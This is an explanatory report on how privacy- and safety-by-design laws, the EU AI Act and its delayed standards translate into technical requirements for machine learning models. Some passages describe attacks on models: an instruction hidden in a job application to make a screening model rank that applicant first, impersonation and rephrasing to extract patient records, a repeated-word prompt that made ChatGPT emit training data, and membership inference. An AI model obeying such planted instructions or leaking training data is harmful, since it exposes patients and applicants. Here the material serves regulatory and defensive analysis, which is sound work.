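# Turning Legal Safety-by-Design Duties into Training Requirements for Machine Learning Models

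## What do design-stage safety laws require, and why do they fit learned models badly?

Privacy-by-design and safety-by-design laws impose design-stage duties, which require companies to build protection into a product before releasing it. The EU has applied one to personal data since 2018. The UK put the phrase "safe by design" at the start of its online safety law in 2023, and Australia's parliament passed a "digital duty of care" for online services in November 2026.

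Most of the people who drafted these duties had ordinary software in mind, where a programmer writes rules and a computer follows them. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) make this point about privacy law in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*. The duties now also apply to learned models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The behaviour of these models comes from numerical weights that a training process fits to data. No programmer writes the rule by which a chatbot answers one question and refuses another. So the maker of a learned model usually can't show a regulator where in the product a protection is implemented, as the maker of ordinary software usually can.

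### Where the duties came from

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, gave the approach its name. Cavoukian, in *Privacy By Design*, dates the concept to the 1990s. Cavoukian's longer guide, also called *Privacy by Design*, explains its seven principles:

1. Prevent privacy harms before they happen; don't wait to remedy them.
2. Make privacy the default, so that a person who does nothing still keeps it.
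3. Embed privacy in the architecture of the system, and don't bolt it on later.
4. Keep full functionality. Privacy and an organisation's other goals need not compete.
5. Protect data over its whole life, from collection to secure destruction.
6. Keep the system's parts and operations visible, so that outsiders can verify that it works as promised.
7. Put the individual user's interests first, through consent, access and correction.

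In October 2010, the world's privacy regulators unanimously endorsed the idea at their annual conference. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), made it binding law in the EU under the name "data protection by design and by default".

Article 25 requires the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put data-protection principles into effect. One such principle is data minimisation, which means processing no more personal data than the purpose needs. The article's only example of a measure is pseudonymisation, or replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. Whether a measure is appropriate depends on "the state of the art", the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of the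 processing, and how likely and how severe the risks to people are. The duty applies both when the controller chooses the means of processing and during the processing itself.

A second paragraph covers defaults. Unless the individual steps in, the system must process only the data that each purpose needs, and must not open personal data to an indefinite number of people. Bygrave (2017) observes in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that this paragraph has no list of qualifying factors, so it looks closer to a guarantee of results. The European Parliament's draft left out the cost factor in the first paragraph, while the Commission and the Council kept it in. By including cost, the law departed from Cavoukian's fourth principle, which treats most trade-offs as unnecessary. The UK kept both paragraphs after leaving the EU, and its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European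 Parliament and of the Council* still had them word for word as of January 2026.

Safety by design extends the approach from personal data to harm in general. Section 1(3) of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* provides that the duties on online services "seek to secure" that those services are "safe by design", with a higher standard of protection for children than for adults. Woods, in *Safety by Design*, reads this statement of aims as a benchmark for the Act's more specific duties that adds no new ones. The Act never defines "safe by design", so Woods draws partly on product-safety law, where a safe product is one that poses no risk in foreseeable use, or only the minimum risk compatible with that use. Woods concludes that a company can't satisfy a by-design duty just by giving users tools and leaving safety to them.

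Australia began with voluntary guidance and later adopted a binding duty. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began work in 2018 on eSafety's *Principles Safety by Design* (2019), which it offered to industry as a "model template". The current version of eSafety's *Safety by Design* keeps the same three principles: the provider's responsibility, the user's empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. It lists eighteen concrete steps under them. One is for providers to evaluate every feature and deal with its risks before releasing it to the public. Most of the others concern reporting channels, moderation, terms of service and staff roles, which a platform full of human users needs. By 2024 the regulator was also applying the approach to AI. In a submission on high-risk AI, eSafety (2024) described assessing threats in advance, designing systems to prevent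 misuse, and monitoring for unanticipated harms after deployment.

The binding version came in 2026 with the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The September exposure draft required anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". What is practicable depends on the likelihood and degree of harm, what the provider knew or ought to have known, the available remedies, and whether their cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". The draft covered services on which users generate material with AI and share it on other platforms. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the bill finally passed on 25 November, after a deal between the government and the Greens. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online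 platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among those with duties under it.

### How developers make a learned model

Developers build a language model in stages.

Developers start by collecting web pages, books, computer code and sometimes licensed or private records. They filter out some of this data, remove duplicates and split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Pretraining comes next. The model begins with random weights. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then nudges all the weights so that the token that really came next would have been a little more probable. The quantity that training pushes up or down is the training objective. In pretraining it is the average prediction error:

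L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ is the model's weights, x_t is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and p_θ is the probability the model gives the correct token after seeing the ones before it. Training lowers the error L over an enormous number of tokens. The formula has no term for privacy, safety or truth. If storing a patient's address in the weights lowers L, training reinforces that just as it reinforces learning grammar.

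Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset that developers choose for a purpose, such as example answers to typical questions or a clinic's own letters. Usually the objective stays the same and only the data change.

Many developers then train the model on a reward. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs, often from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Much of the conversational behaviour users notice in a chatbot, including its refusals, comes from fine-tuning and reward training.

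Evaluation means running the trained model on test inputs and measuring what it does. An evaluation is a release test when the developer sets a threshold in advance and won't deploy a model that misses it.

A deployed model is part of a product that also contains ordinary software, such as logins, logs, filters on inputs and outputs, and written instructions sent to the model with each request. The developer may later fine-tune the model again, replace it with a newer one or change the instructions, and any of these updates can affect behaviour the developer didn't intend to change.

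A large developer often does everything up to the first evaluation, and a smaller firm then fine-tunes and deploys the result.

### One rule in two systems

The rule that a clinic must not show a patient's record to strangers was at issue in *I v Finland* (2008), which Bygrave treats as an early judicial version of data protection by design. A woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her file at a public hospital, but she could not prove it because the hospital kept no full log of who consulted its records. Finnish law offered compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough and that she was owed "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access".

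In a database, a programmer can turn the rule into something like this:

```
def read_record(user, patient):
    write_log(user, patient)
    if user not in care_team(patient):
        raise AccessDenied
    return records[patient]
```

An inspector can read these lines and see that they log every request and turn away anyone outside the care team. The inspector then has to confirm that the care-team list is right and that no other route leads to the records, such as an unprotected backup. This can be hard in a big system, and real hospitals get it wrong, but whether the records are protected is a question with a definite answer. Any flaw is in a specific place, and fixing it doesn't disturb the rest of the program.

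Now suppose the clinic fine-tunes a language model on the same records so that it can draft letters to patients. During training, the text of each record slightly shifts a very large number of weights (the model's parameters). According to Addae and colleagues, user data may be spread across these weights and by-products of processing such as caches, whereas a traditional database would hold discrete records. When a stranger types a question about a named patient, the model computes probabilities for the next token from all those weights together, so there is no `if` statement to read. The clinic may have trained the model to refuse such questions, but it generates a refusal from those probabilities, as it does any other output.

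The remaining option is to test the model. Suppose a tester asks it n questions, drawn at random from the kind that users ask, and it discloses nothing. If the true chance of disclosure per question is p, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 3,000 clean answers, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the model leaks on fewer than about one question in a thousand. A clinic's model that answers 100,000 questions a month could pass this test and still leak up to about 100 times a month. More testing can lower this limit but never bring it to zero, so testing alone cannot meet the Strasbourg court's standard of "exclude any possibility".

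A worse problem is that the calculation holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. A stranger who wants the record will choose questions to get it, by rephrasing, pretending to be the patient's doctor, or pasting in half of a letter and asking for the rest. The test result also applies to only one set of weights, so the clinic has to start again after the next round of fine-tuning. The five lines of database code, by contrast, stay correct until somebody edits them or something they rely on.

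The clinic can avoid much of this problem by keeping the records out of training, leaving them in the database, and letting the product fetch a record for the model only after the ordinary access check has passed. The model then never receives a patient's record in response to a stranger's request. The old kind of inspection still works when a protection can be written in code, and a sensible reading of "appropriate technical measures" would often lead a clinic to this design. This design doesn't help with what the model has already absorbed in training, or with harms that don't involve access to stored information, such as encouraging self-harm in a conversation.

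### Where the wording assumes written code

Under Cavoukian's sixth principle, a system's component parts should stay visible and open to independent verification. A developer could satisfy this literally by publishing every weight of a language model, but a reader still couldn't tell from the weights whether the model will disclose a record.

According to Woods, by-design duties rest on the idea that the people who make a technology determine what it allows, and users cannot go beyond those limits. This is about right for a social network. The developers of a language model also determine what it can do, but only indirectly, and they discover its capabilities by trying it, sometimes after release. A duty to remove a hazard at the design stage assumes that developers can identify it then.

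The Australian draft shows the assumption more clearly because it lists five specific "design features": recommendations that draw on a user's account information, endless feeds, displays of how many people viewed a post, material that disappears after a time, and features that work only for logged-in users. A team built each of these and can switch it off. A chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user is not such a feature, because nobody specified it and nobody can simply switch it off. A regulator could still address it under the general duty to protect people from seriously harmful material, but would have only the words "reasonably practicable" as guidance.

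Article 25 of the GDPR places its design duty on the controller, starting when the controller determines the means of processing. Bygrave noted, with cloud platforms and connected devices in mind, that somebody else may have designed the technology well before then. By the time a clinic chooses a language model to buy, for example, another company has gathered the data, pretrained the model and trained it on a reward. That company has its own duties if it processed personal data in training. For the clinic's later use, though, it may be just a "producer", and the GDPR's preamble provides only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Bygrave reads the regulation to mean that controllers should pass the duty upstream through their choice of suppliers, but a small clinic may not be able to demand much of a large AI developer.

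### What a requirement can attach to

If no line of code embodies the protection, a lawmaker has to attach the requirement to something else. There are four candidates.

| Attached to | A requirement on the clinic's model | What an inspector can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data | Remove names and record numbers before training | The files: search them, sample them, trace where they came from |
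| The training procedure and objective | Use a training method that limits the influence of any one record | The training code, settings and logs, and whether the run followed them |
| The measured behaviour | Disclose nothing on a fixed number of test questions | The test results, by repeating the tests or adding new ones |
| The documents | Write a risk assessment and name the person who approved release | Whether the papers exist, are complete and agree with one another |

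Data are the easiest of these to inspect, because an inspector can check whether a file contains a patient's name. But a letter without a name can still identify someone through a rare disease and a small town, and even a model trained on clean files can produce harmful text that appears nowhere in them. Pretraining collections are so large that an inspector can only sample them, and the clinic in the example may never have seen the one used for its model.

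If a rule governs the training procedure, an inspector can confirm that the developer followed it, but whether that protects anyone depends on what is known about the method. A few methods have a mathematical proof of the protection they give. The main example is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Training on a reward has no comparable proof, so an inspector can verify that the developer penalised disclosures in training and still not know how the model will behave when a question is phrased in an unfamiliar way.

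Measured behaviour is closest to what the laws are about, since people suffer from what a model does rather than from its training settings. Measuring it has all the limits of the clinic's test. It also gives developers a reason to train for the test, which is a reason to let the inspector add questions they haven't seen.

Design duties most readily require documents, because these are easy to demand and a regulator can read them without employing engineers. eSafety's steps include a documented impact assessment, the Australian draft made risk assessments mandatory, and the GDPR requires an impact assessment where processing is likely to put people at high risk. Good documentation can show that a company considered a danger, but not that it removed it. Woods takes section 1(3) of the UK Act to cover both the process and the finished design, and on that reading documents alone would not be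 enough.

Attempts to translate the law for learned models tend to use several of these points of attachment. Addae and colleagues, for instance, take principles from EU, US and Canadian privacy law and assign controls to four phases (data collection, training, operation and monitoring, and continuous validation). Their worked example is an AI tutor for children under 13. Using several points seems right, because each misses something another can catch, but a list of controls does not establish how much of each is enough.

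### Vague before machine learning

Researchers complained that design duties were too vague to build from before those duties were applied to AI. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz objected that the privacy-by-design principles left open questions about how engineers should apply them to an actual system. They proposed starting with data minimisation and showed what it could mean in two designs, an electronic petition that hides who signed and a road toll that bills drivers without revealing where they have been. In 2013, Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good argued that someone has to translate fair information practices, the older rules on which privacy by design builds, into engineering and usability requirements. They examined ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook to show which specific practices could have prevented them.

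Bygrave criticised the language of Article 25 as vague and complex, and authoritative guidance on how to meet it was scarce. A regulator will struggle to impose a stiff penalty for breach of such a general duty. Bygrave writes that the article's legalese works as "a form of encryption" to engineers without legal training. Bygrave also doubted that controllers had a healthy market of privacy-protecting products to buy from.

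The number of complaints about this vagueness makes its harm to engineers' work seem more certain than it is. *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Ruohonen, 2025) examined 21 papers that define or characterise legal requirements on software. Ambiguity and engineers' lack of legal knowledge were among the most frequent themes, but none of the papers backed its claims with empirical evidence. This suggests that the critics have mostly been repeating one another, though the sample is small and excludes paywalled papers, so it can't show that they are wrong.

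The dispute resumed in 2026 over Australia's digital duty of care bill. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued on behalf of a US technology-policy think tank that the bill's definitions were too broad and would complicate compliance. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has a separate section on the clarity of the central standard.

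Defenders of open wording reply that it lets a law outlast the technology of its day. A 2016 statute that prescribed particular measures would have been written around the databases of that time. What counts as "the state of the art" changes as engineering improves, without an amendment, and Article 25 applies to language models that did not exist when the EU adopted it. Bygrave criticizes the article but concedes much of this, accepting that it sets goals, that it cannot reasonably be expected to give detailed design guidance, and that the detail has to come from elsewhere.

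The reply is a good one for ordinary software. Engineers could interpret "appropriate measures" for a clinic's database through established practice, because they already knew what an access check was and how to tell whether one worked. Much of that practice is missing for learned models. It is unclear which measures the law requires, whether any available measure would achieve the law's aim, and how anyone could tell. The EU largely leaves the detail for high-risk AI to the technical standards under the AI Act.

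## Who turns the laws into technical specifications?

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure for any of the three. EU lawmakers left the detail to voluntary technical standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. By October 2026, this process had produced one standard with legal effect, which covers how a company manages quality, not how accurate or robust its system must be.

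### From "appropriate" to a test

If a company sells a machine learning model for screening job applications, which is a high-risk use under the Act, its engineers need to know which tests to run and what score is good enough. Article 15 requires the company to state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also requires the system to resist errors and attacks, such as poisoned training data or inputs built to mislead the model. But it doesn't specify which metrics to use or what level to reach.

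The next document is the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. The request leaves their committee, JTC 21, to decide what level of accuracy and robustness is appropriate. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, accuracy is item 6 of the request and robustness is item 7, and JTC 21 assigned both to a draft called the AI trustworthiness framework.

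The committee has not settled it. Part 2 of the framework covered both accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards body DIN, lists it as a project begun in May 2025. DIN now lists the two topics separately, with accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, two days after Article 15 was originally due to apply to hiring systems. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A text that has to serve credit scoring, border control and hiring can hardly contain a pass mark for job applications. Cybersecurity has its own draft, which went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

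So the engineers have to choose for themselves. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them are suitable. A model that rejects everyone is 90% accurate, so accuracy is a poor metric here, and the engineers also need to count how many suitable people the model turns away. Now suppose a model correctly classifies 96% of the 9,000 applicants with unbroken careers and 76% of the 1,000 who took a career break. Its overall accuracy is (8,640 + 760) / 10,000, or 94%. It passes a test that requires 93% accuracy across all applicants, but fails one that requires 93% for each group.

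For robustness, the engineers could reword each application without changing its facts and count how often the decision changes. For cybersecurity, they could hide an instruction in an application telling the model to rank that applicant first. Both tests are easy to write, but it is hard to decide how many changed decisions or successful attacks are acceptable, and neither the statute nor the request gives guidance on this.

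The European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make this harder. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and that its tests should be reproducible. Under the same checklist, standards writers should avoid interpreting the law. But a committee interprets the law if it decides that 93% is "appropriate", and leaves the choice open if it doesn't decide. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

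### Why companies want a standard

A company may ignore harmonised standards, but it then has to persuade regulators with its own evidence that its AI system's accuracy is appropriate. If it follows a standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The Commission describes such companies as "automatically deemed compliant" and believes businesses want the standards because of this legal certainty.

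The letter opening the European Ombudsman's inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance. The AI Act gives makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, another reason to follow these standards. A provider that applies harmonised standards in full may assess its own system, while one with no standards to apply must generally pay an outside body to do it.

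The presumption goes no further than the standard does. A company that follows a standard on quality management gains nothing under Article 15.

### One standard in three and a half years

European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) sets out the deadlines for the standards. Digital Policy Alert gives the dates for the standard the committee finished, and the law firm Cooley lists the new dates for the high-risk duties.

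| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law postponing the high-risk duties |
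| 14 October 2026 | The presumption of conformity takes effect for EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The delay is partly because the Commission sent its first request more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee started work on requirements that were still changing. The committee also works by consensus and has to deal with comments on every draft. By late 2025 it was trying to limit the time this took. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), a trade union bulletin, reports a new calendar under which the time for resolving comments would be "strictly timeboxed".

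The committee couldn't adopt an existing international standard either. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems for AI, and rejected it as a way to meet the Act's quality-management article. One reason was that "risk" has different meanings in the two texts. In ISO management standards it concerns uncertainty in meeting an organisation's objectives, whereas in the Act it concerns harm to people. A firm could therefore manage risks to its objectives well but manage risks to people badly.

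CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard, which gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Firms that follow it are now presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. An auditor can use it to check that the hiring company has a testing procedure and follows it. But the company still has no standard for deciding whether 94% accuracy is enough, or whether 76% for one group is too low.

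According to a Luxembourg government sheet on Portail Qualité, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published documents include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The draft on risk management was still in development.

### Did the Omnibus fix anything?

The EU responded to the delay by postponing the deadlines. On 29 June 2026, the Council completed the adoption of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble lists the late standards as one cause of a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Under the old timetable, duties for hiring, credit and similar uses would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

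The postponement is defensible. Without it, companies would have had to meet duties that nobody had translated into tests, and regulators in 27 countries might each have translated them differently. Cooley describes the extra time as a chance to complete the standards and for firms to build compliance programmes around them.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it asks too little could make the same criticism. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component and eases some paperwork for mid-sized firms. An engineer could not learn what accuracy is appropriate from any of the main changes Cooley lists. The new dates are also fixed, so the duties for hiring systems will start in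 December 2027 even if the accuracy standard is still a draft.

The postponement also increases the number of exempt systems. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays materially the same. For learned models, it is unclear what counts as the same design. Fine-tuning a model on another year of applications may change its behaviour considerably while leaving its architecture unchanged.

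### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of large language models have separate duties under the Act, which have applied since August 2025. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards for these duties by October 2026. It points developers instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and under it developers set their own risk thresholds for release.

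The Code is voluntary. Under the Act, developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and those that don't sign must use other adequate means to show that they comply. The Commission can also consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the Code gives a developer no presumption of conformity. The Act grants that presumption to harmonised standards, which a recognised European body must write at the Commission's request and which the Commission must then assess and cite in the Official Journal. The Code's drafters followed a different, faster procedure. A developer that keeps every commitment in the Code therefore has good evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission would not have to rebut a legal presumption to find a breach.

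### Working without standards

Researchers tried to supply the missing tests. In October 2024, Philipp Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which they presented as the first technical interpretation of the Act for language models. They derived 18 technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble and matched them to 27 benchmarks. Some of the robustness benchmarks, for example, test whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question is changed slightly. They then tested 12 models on these benchmarks, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

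The models did worst on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The researchers suggested that developers had prioritized capabilities over these qualities. They also found that the benchmarks were weak in some of these areas, so a good score was not always reliable evidence of the quality being tested.

Developers have since replaced those 12 models, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The mapping is more useful because it shows that people can turn much of the Act into something measurable. It doesn't show what score the law requires, and the researchers had no authority to decide that. A general benchmark also can't replace testing a model in its actual use. A language model may answer reworded exam questions consistently and still handle career breaks badly when it screens job applications.

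For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) and two colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU about how people inside companies were coping. The interviews took place between April and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Ten of the practitioners worked with data or models, in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four did legal and compliance work at audit firms. The researchers asked about real problems and also used three invented cases, which let people talk about bad practice without accusing their employers: a model that performs badly for one group, a dataset of unclear origin, and preparation for an audit.

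Most participants knew the GDPR well and the AI Act less consistently. They generally understood what the rules were for, but not how to turn them into daily engineering tasks. Several said that fairness fixes rarely had clear acceptance criteria, the same problem the hiring company had. An engineer at a bank described the decision to fix a biased model as a negotiation with a business that "still wants the model live". Another participant admitted that the team might try a dataset of doubtful origin just to see whether it helped.

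Records were a problem too. The teams' tools could show that a model had changed, but not why it had changed or whether the change affected its legal basis. One participant spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report. The "detective work" in the paper's title refers to reconstructing the reasons behind old decisions. Responsibility was often unclear. A data analyst recalled expecting the legal department to review certain procedures, while "Legal thought we were controlling it."

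The interviews give evidence of the kinds of problem that occur, but they can't show how common those problems are. The sample was fourteen people recruited through professional networks and events, and it leans towards large companies. The findings also rely on what participants reported rather than what the researchers saw. Standards would help with some of these problems, since participants asked for templates, checklists and plain explanations of what regulators expect. They would help less when a business wants to launch this week, or when a company needs to remove one person's data from models it has already trained.

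### Should standards bodies decide this?

Since 1985, European legislators have set "essential requirements" in product law and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Defenders of this arrangement say these bodies have the necessary expertise and can revise a standard without amending the law. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that it is reasonable for companies to help write the standards they will use.

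The argument from expertise is strong. Few legislators could design the test with reworded applications, and a bad test written into a statute would be hard to remove. The argument from speed is weaker so far. CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to produce one standard with legal effect, while the EU proposed, negotiated and published the Omnibus in about eight months. The comparison is a little unfair, because changing dates is easier than writing specifications, and revising a standard may be quicker than writing the first version.

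Critics object mainly to the kind of decision that the committee has to make. The Commission asked for standards that help to minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The European Ombudsman therefore concluded that the standards bodies face "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, not only technical ones. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret such rights. In the hiring example, deciding whether 94% overall can excuse 76% for people who took a career break means deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates.

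Outsiders cannot easily find out who is answering such questions. The committee's minutes are not public, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. According to the group's own count, which Euronews (2025) reported, 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society.

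The Commission cites a different survey, by a task group within the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures are closer than they look, because Corporate Europe Observatory's count also leaves 45% for everyone outside business, and some consultants may have described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because there is no public list of the experts.

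The Commission defends the confidentiality on legal grounds. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. It argues that drafts and minutes are not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The public can comment on a draft during a formal enquiry. Seven Commission officials observe the committee without a vote, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited.

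Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she also stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public.

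That outcome clears the Commission of wrongdoing but leaves much of the critics' case unanswered. A final review can catch a standard that plainly falls short of the Act. It is less useful for reopening a choice between two defensible thresholds, because the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The committee makes that choice during drafting, the stage the public can see least.

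It would be better for standards bodies to specify how to measure error for each group, and for someone who has to defend the decision in public to set the acceptable level. China's regulators already set some numbers themselves. The AI Act could allow something similar, because it lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In early 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so for now, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

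## What does privacy by design require of a training run?

The GDPR protects personal data, so most of its duties no longer apply to a trained model if the developer can show that the model contains none. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out what a developer would have to show. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators agree on common positions, adopted the opinion after Ireland's regulator asked when an AI model counts as anonymous. The Board wrote it to guide regulators' assessments, but it is also the closest thing European developers have to a privacy specification for a training run.

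### The anonymity test

Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for every person in the training data, both that someone could extract that person's data from the weights and that a user could obtain it by querying the model, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were not meant to have the model. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of anonymity for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a clinic's staff can open.

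If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the Board considers that even unlawful training would not make its later use unlawful. If the model isn't anonymous, a company that deploys it should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a much simpler position in a July 2024 discussion paper, which argued that large language models store no personal data. Training splits text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them. On this view, nothing in the weights relates to a particular person, and recovering training text takes more effort than the law requires regulators to consider. Developers would still need a lawful basis for training. People could still demand correction of a chatbot's output about them, but they would have no claim over the weights.

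The EDPB declined to adopt this as a general rule. It reasoned that personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form nobody can read directly. This seems right, since a compressed file also has no readable names in it until someone unpacks it. Hamburg's point about effort still counts under the Board's test, however, and some models may well pass.

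The Board lists the evidence that regulators should look for:

| Evidence | What a regulator should examine |
| --- | --- |
| Sources | How the developer chose them, whether they suit the purpose, and whether it excluded inappropriate ones |
| Data preparation | Whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, how it reduced the volume of personal data, and what it filtered out |
| Training method | Techniques that stop a model from fitting its examples too closely, and privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy |
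| Outputs | Measures that make the model less likely to disclose training data when users query it |
| Engineering checks | Audits, code reviews and a theoretical analysis of the chosen measures |
| Attack tests | The scope, frequency, quantity and quality of tests against known attacks |
| Documents | Impact assessments, the data protection officer's advice, and reports of who tested the model, when and how |

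No item on the list is decisive, and the Board gives no figure for "insignificant". It accepts that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the developer breached the duty to demonstrate compliance, even without extracting anyone's data.

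The Board calls data protection by design (Article 25) "an essential safeguard" that regulators should assess, but lists it among the provisions its opinion does not analyse. Developers therefore have to infer the design duty from the anonymity test. That test is stricter in one respect, because it depends on how likely disclosure is, however much the developer spent, whereas Article 25 takes cost into account. A model could therefore fail the test and still comply with Article 25.

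### What models memorise

A model memorises a training example when it stores the example in its weights in a form that someone can recover. This lowers the training error on details such as a person's phone number, which the model can't predict from grammar or general knowledge.

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produces the next 50. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), found that the share of passages a model completed rose steadily with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output training text instead,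 some of it with personal contact details. Chat training had made such output rare in ordinary use but had not removed the text from the model's weights.

Newer models seem to memorise less on average. In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team (2025) ran the 50-token test on several generations of Google's open Gemma models, using about a million training samples. It found memorisation in every model trained in the ordinary way, but the rate fell over time as Google changed the architecture and training recipe. Memorisation also varies widely between texts. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely but had not memorised most of the books they tested.

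### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's prediction error on the record and guesses "yes" if the error is lower than expected from a model that had never seen it. In a stronger version, the attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, to find out what error to expect in each case.

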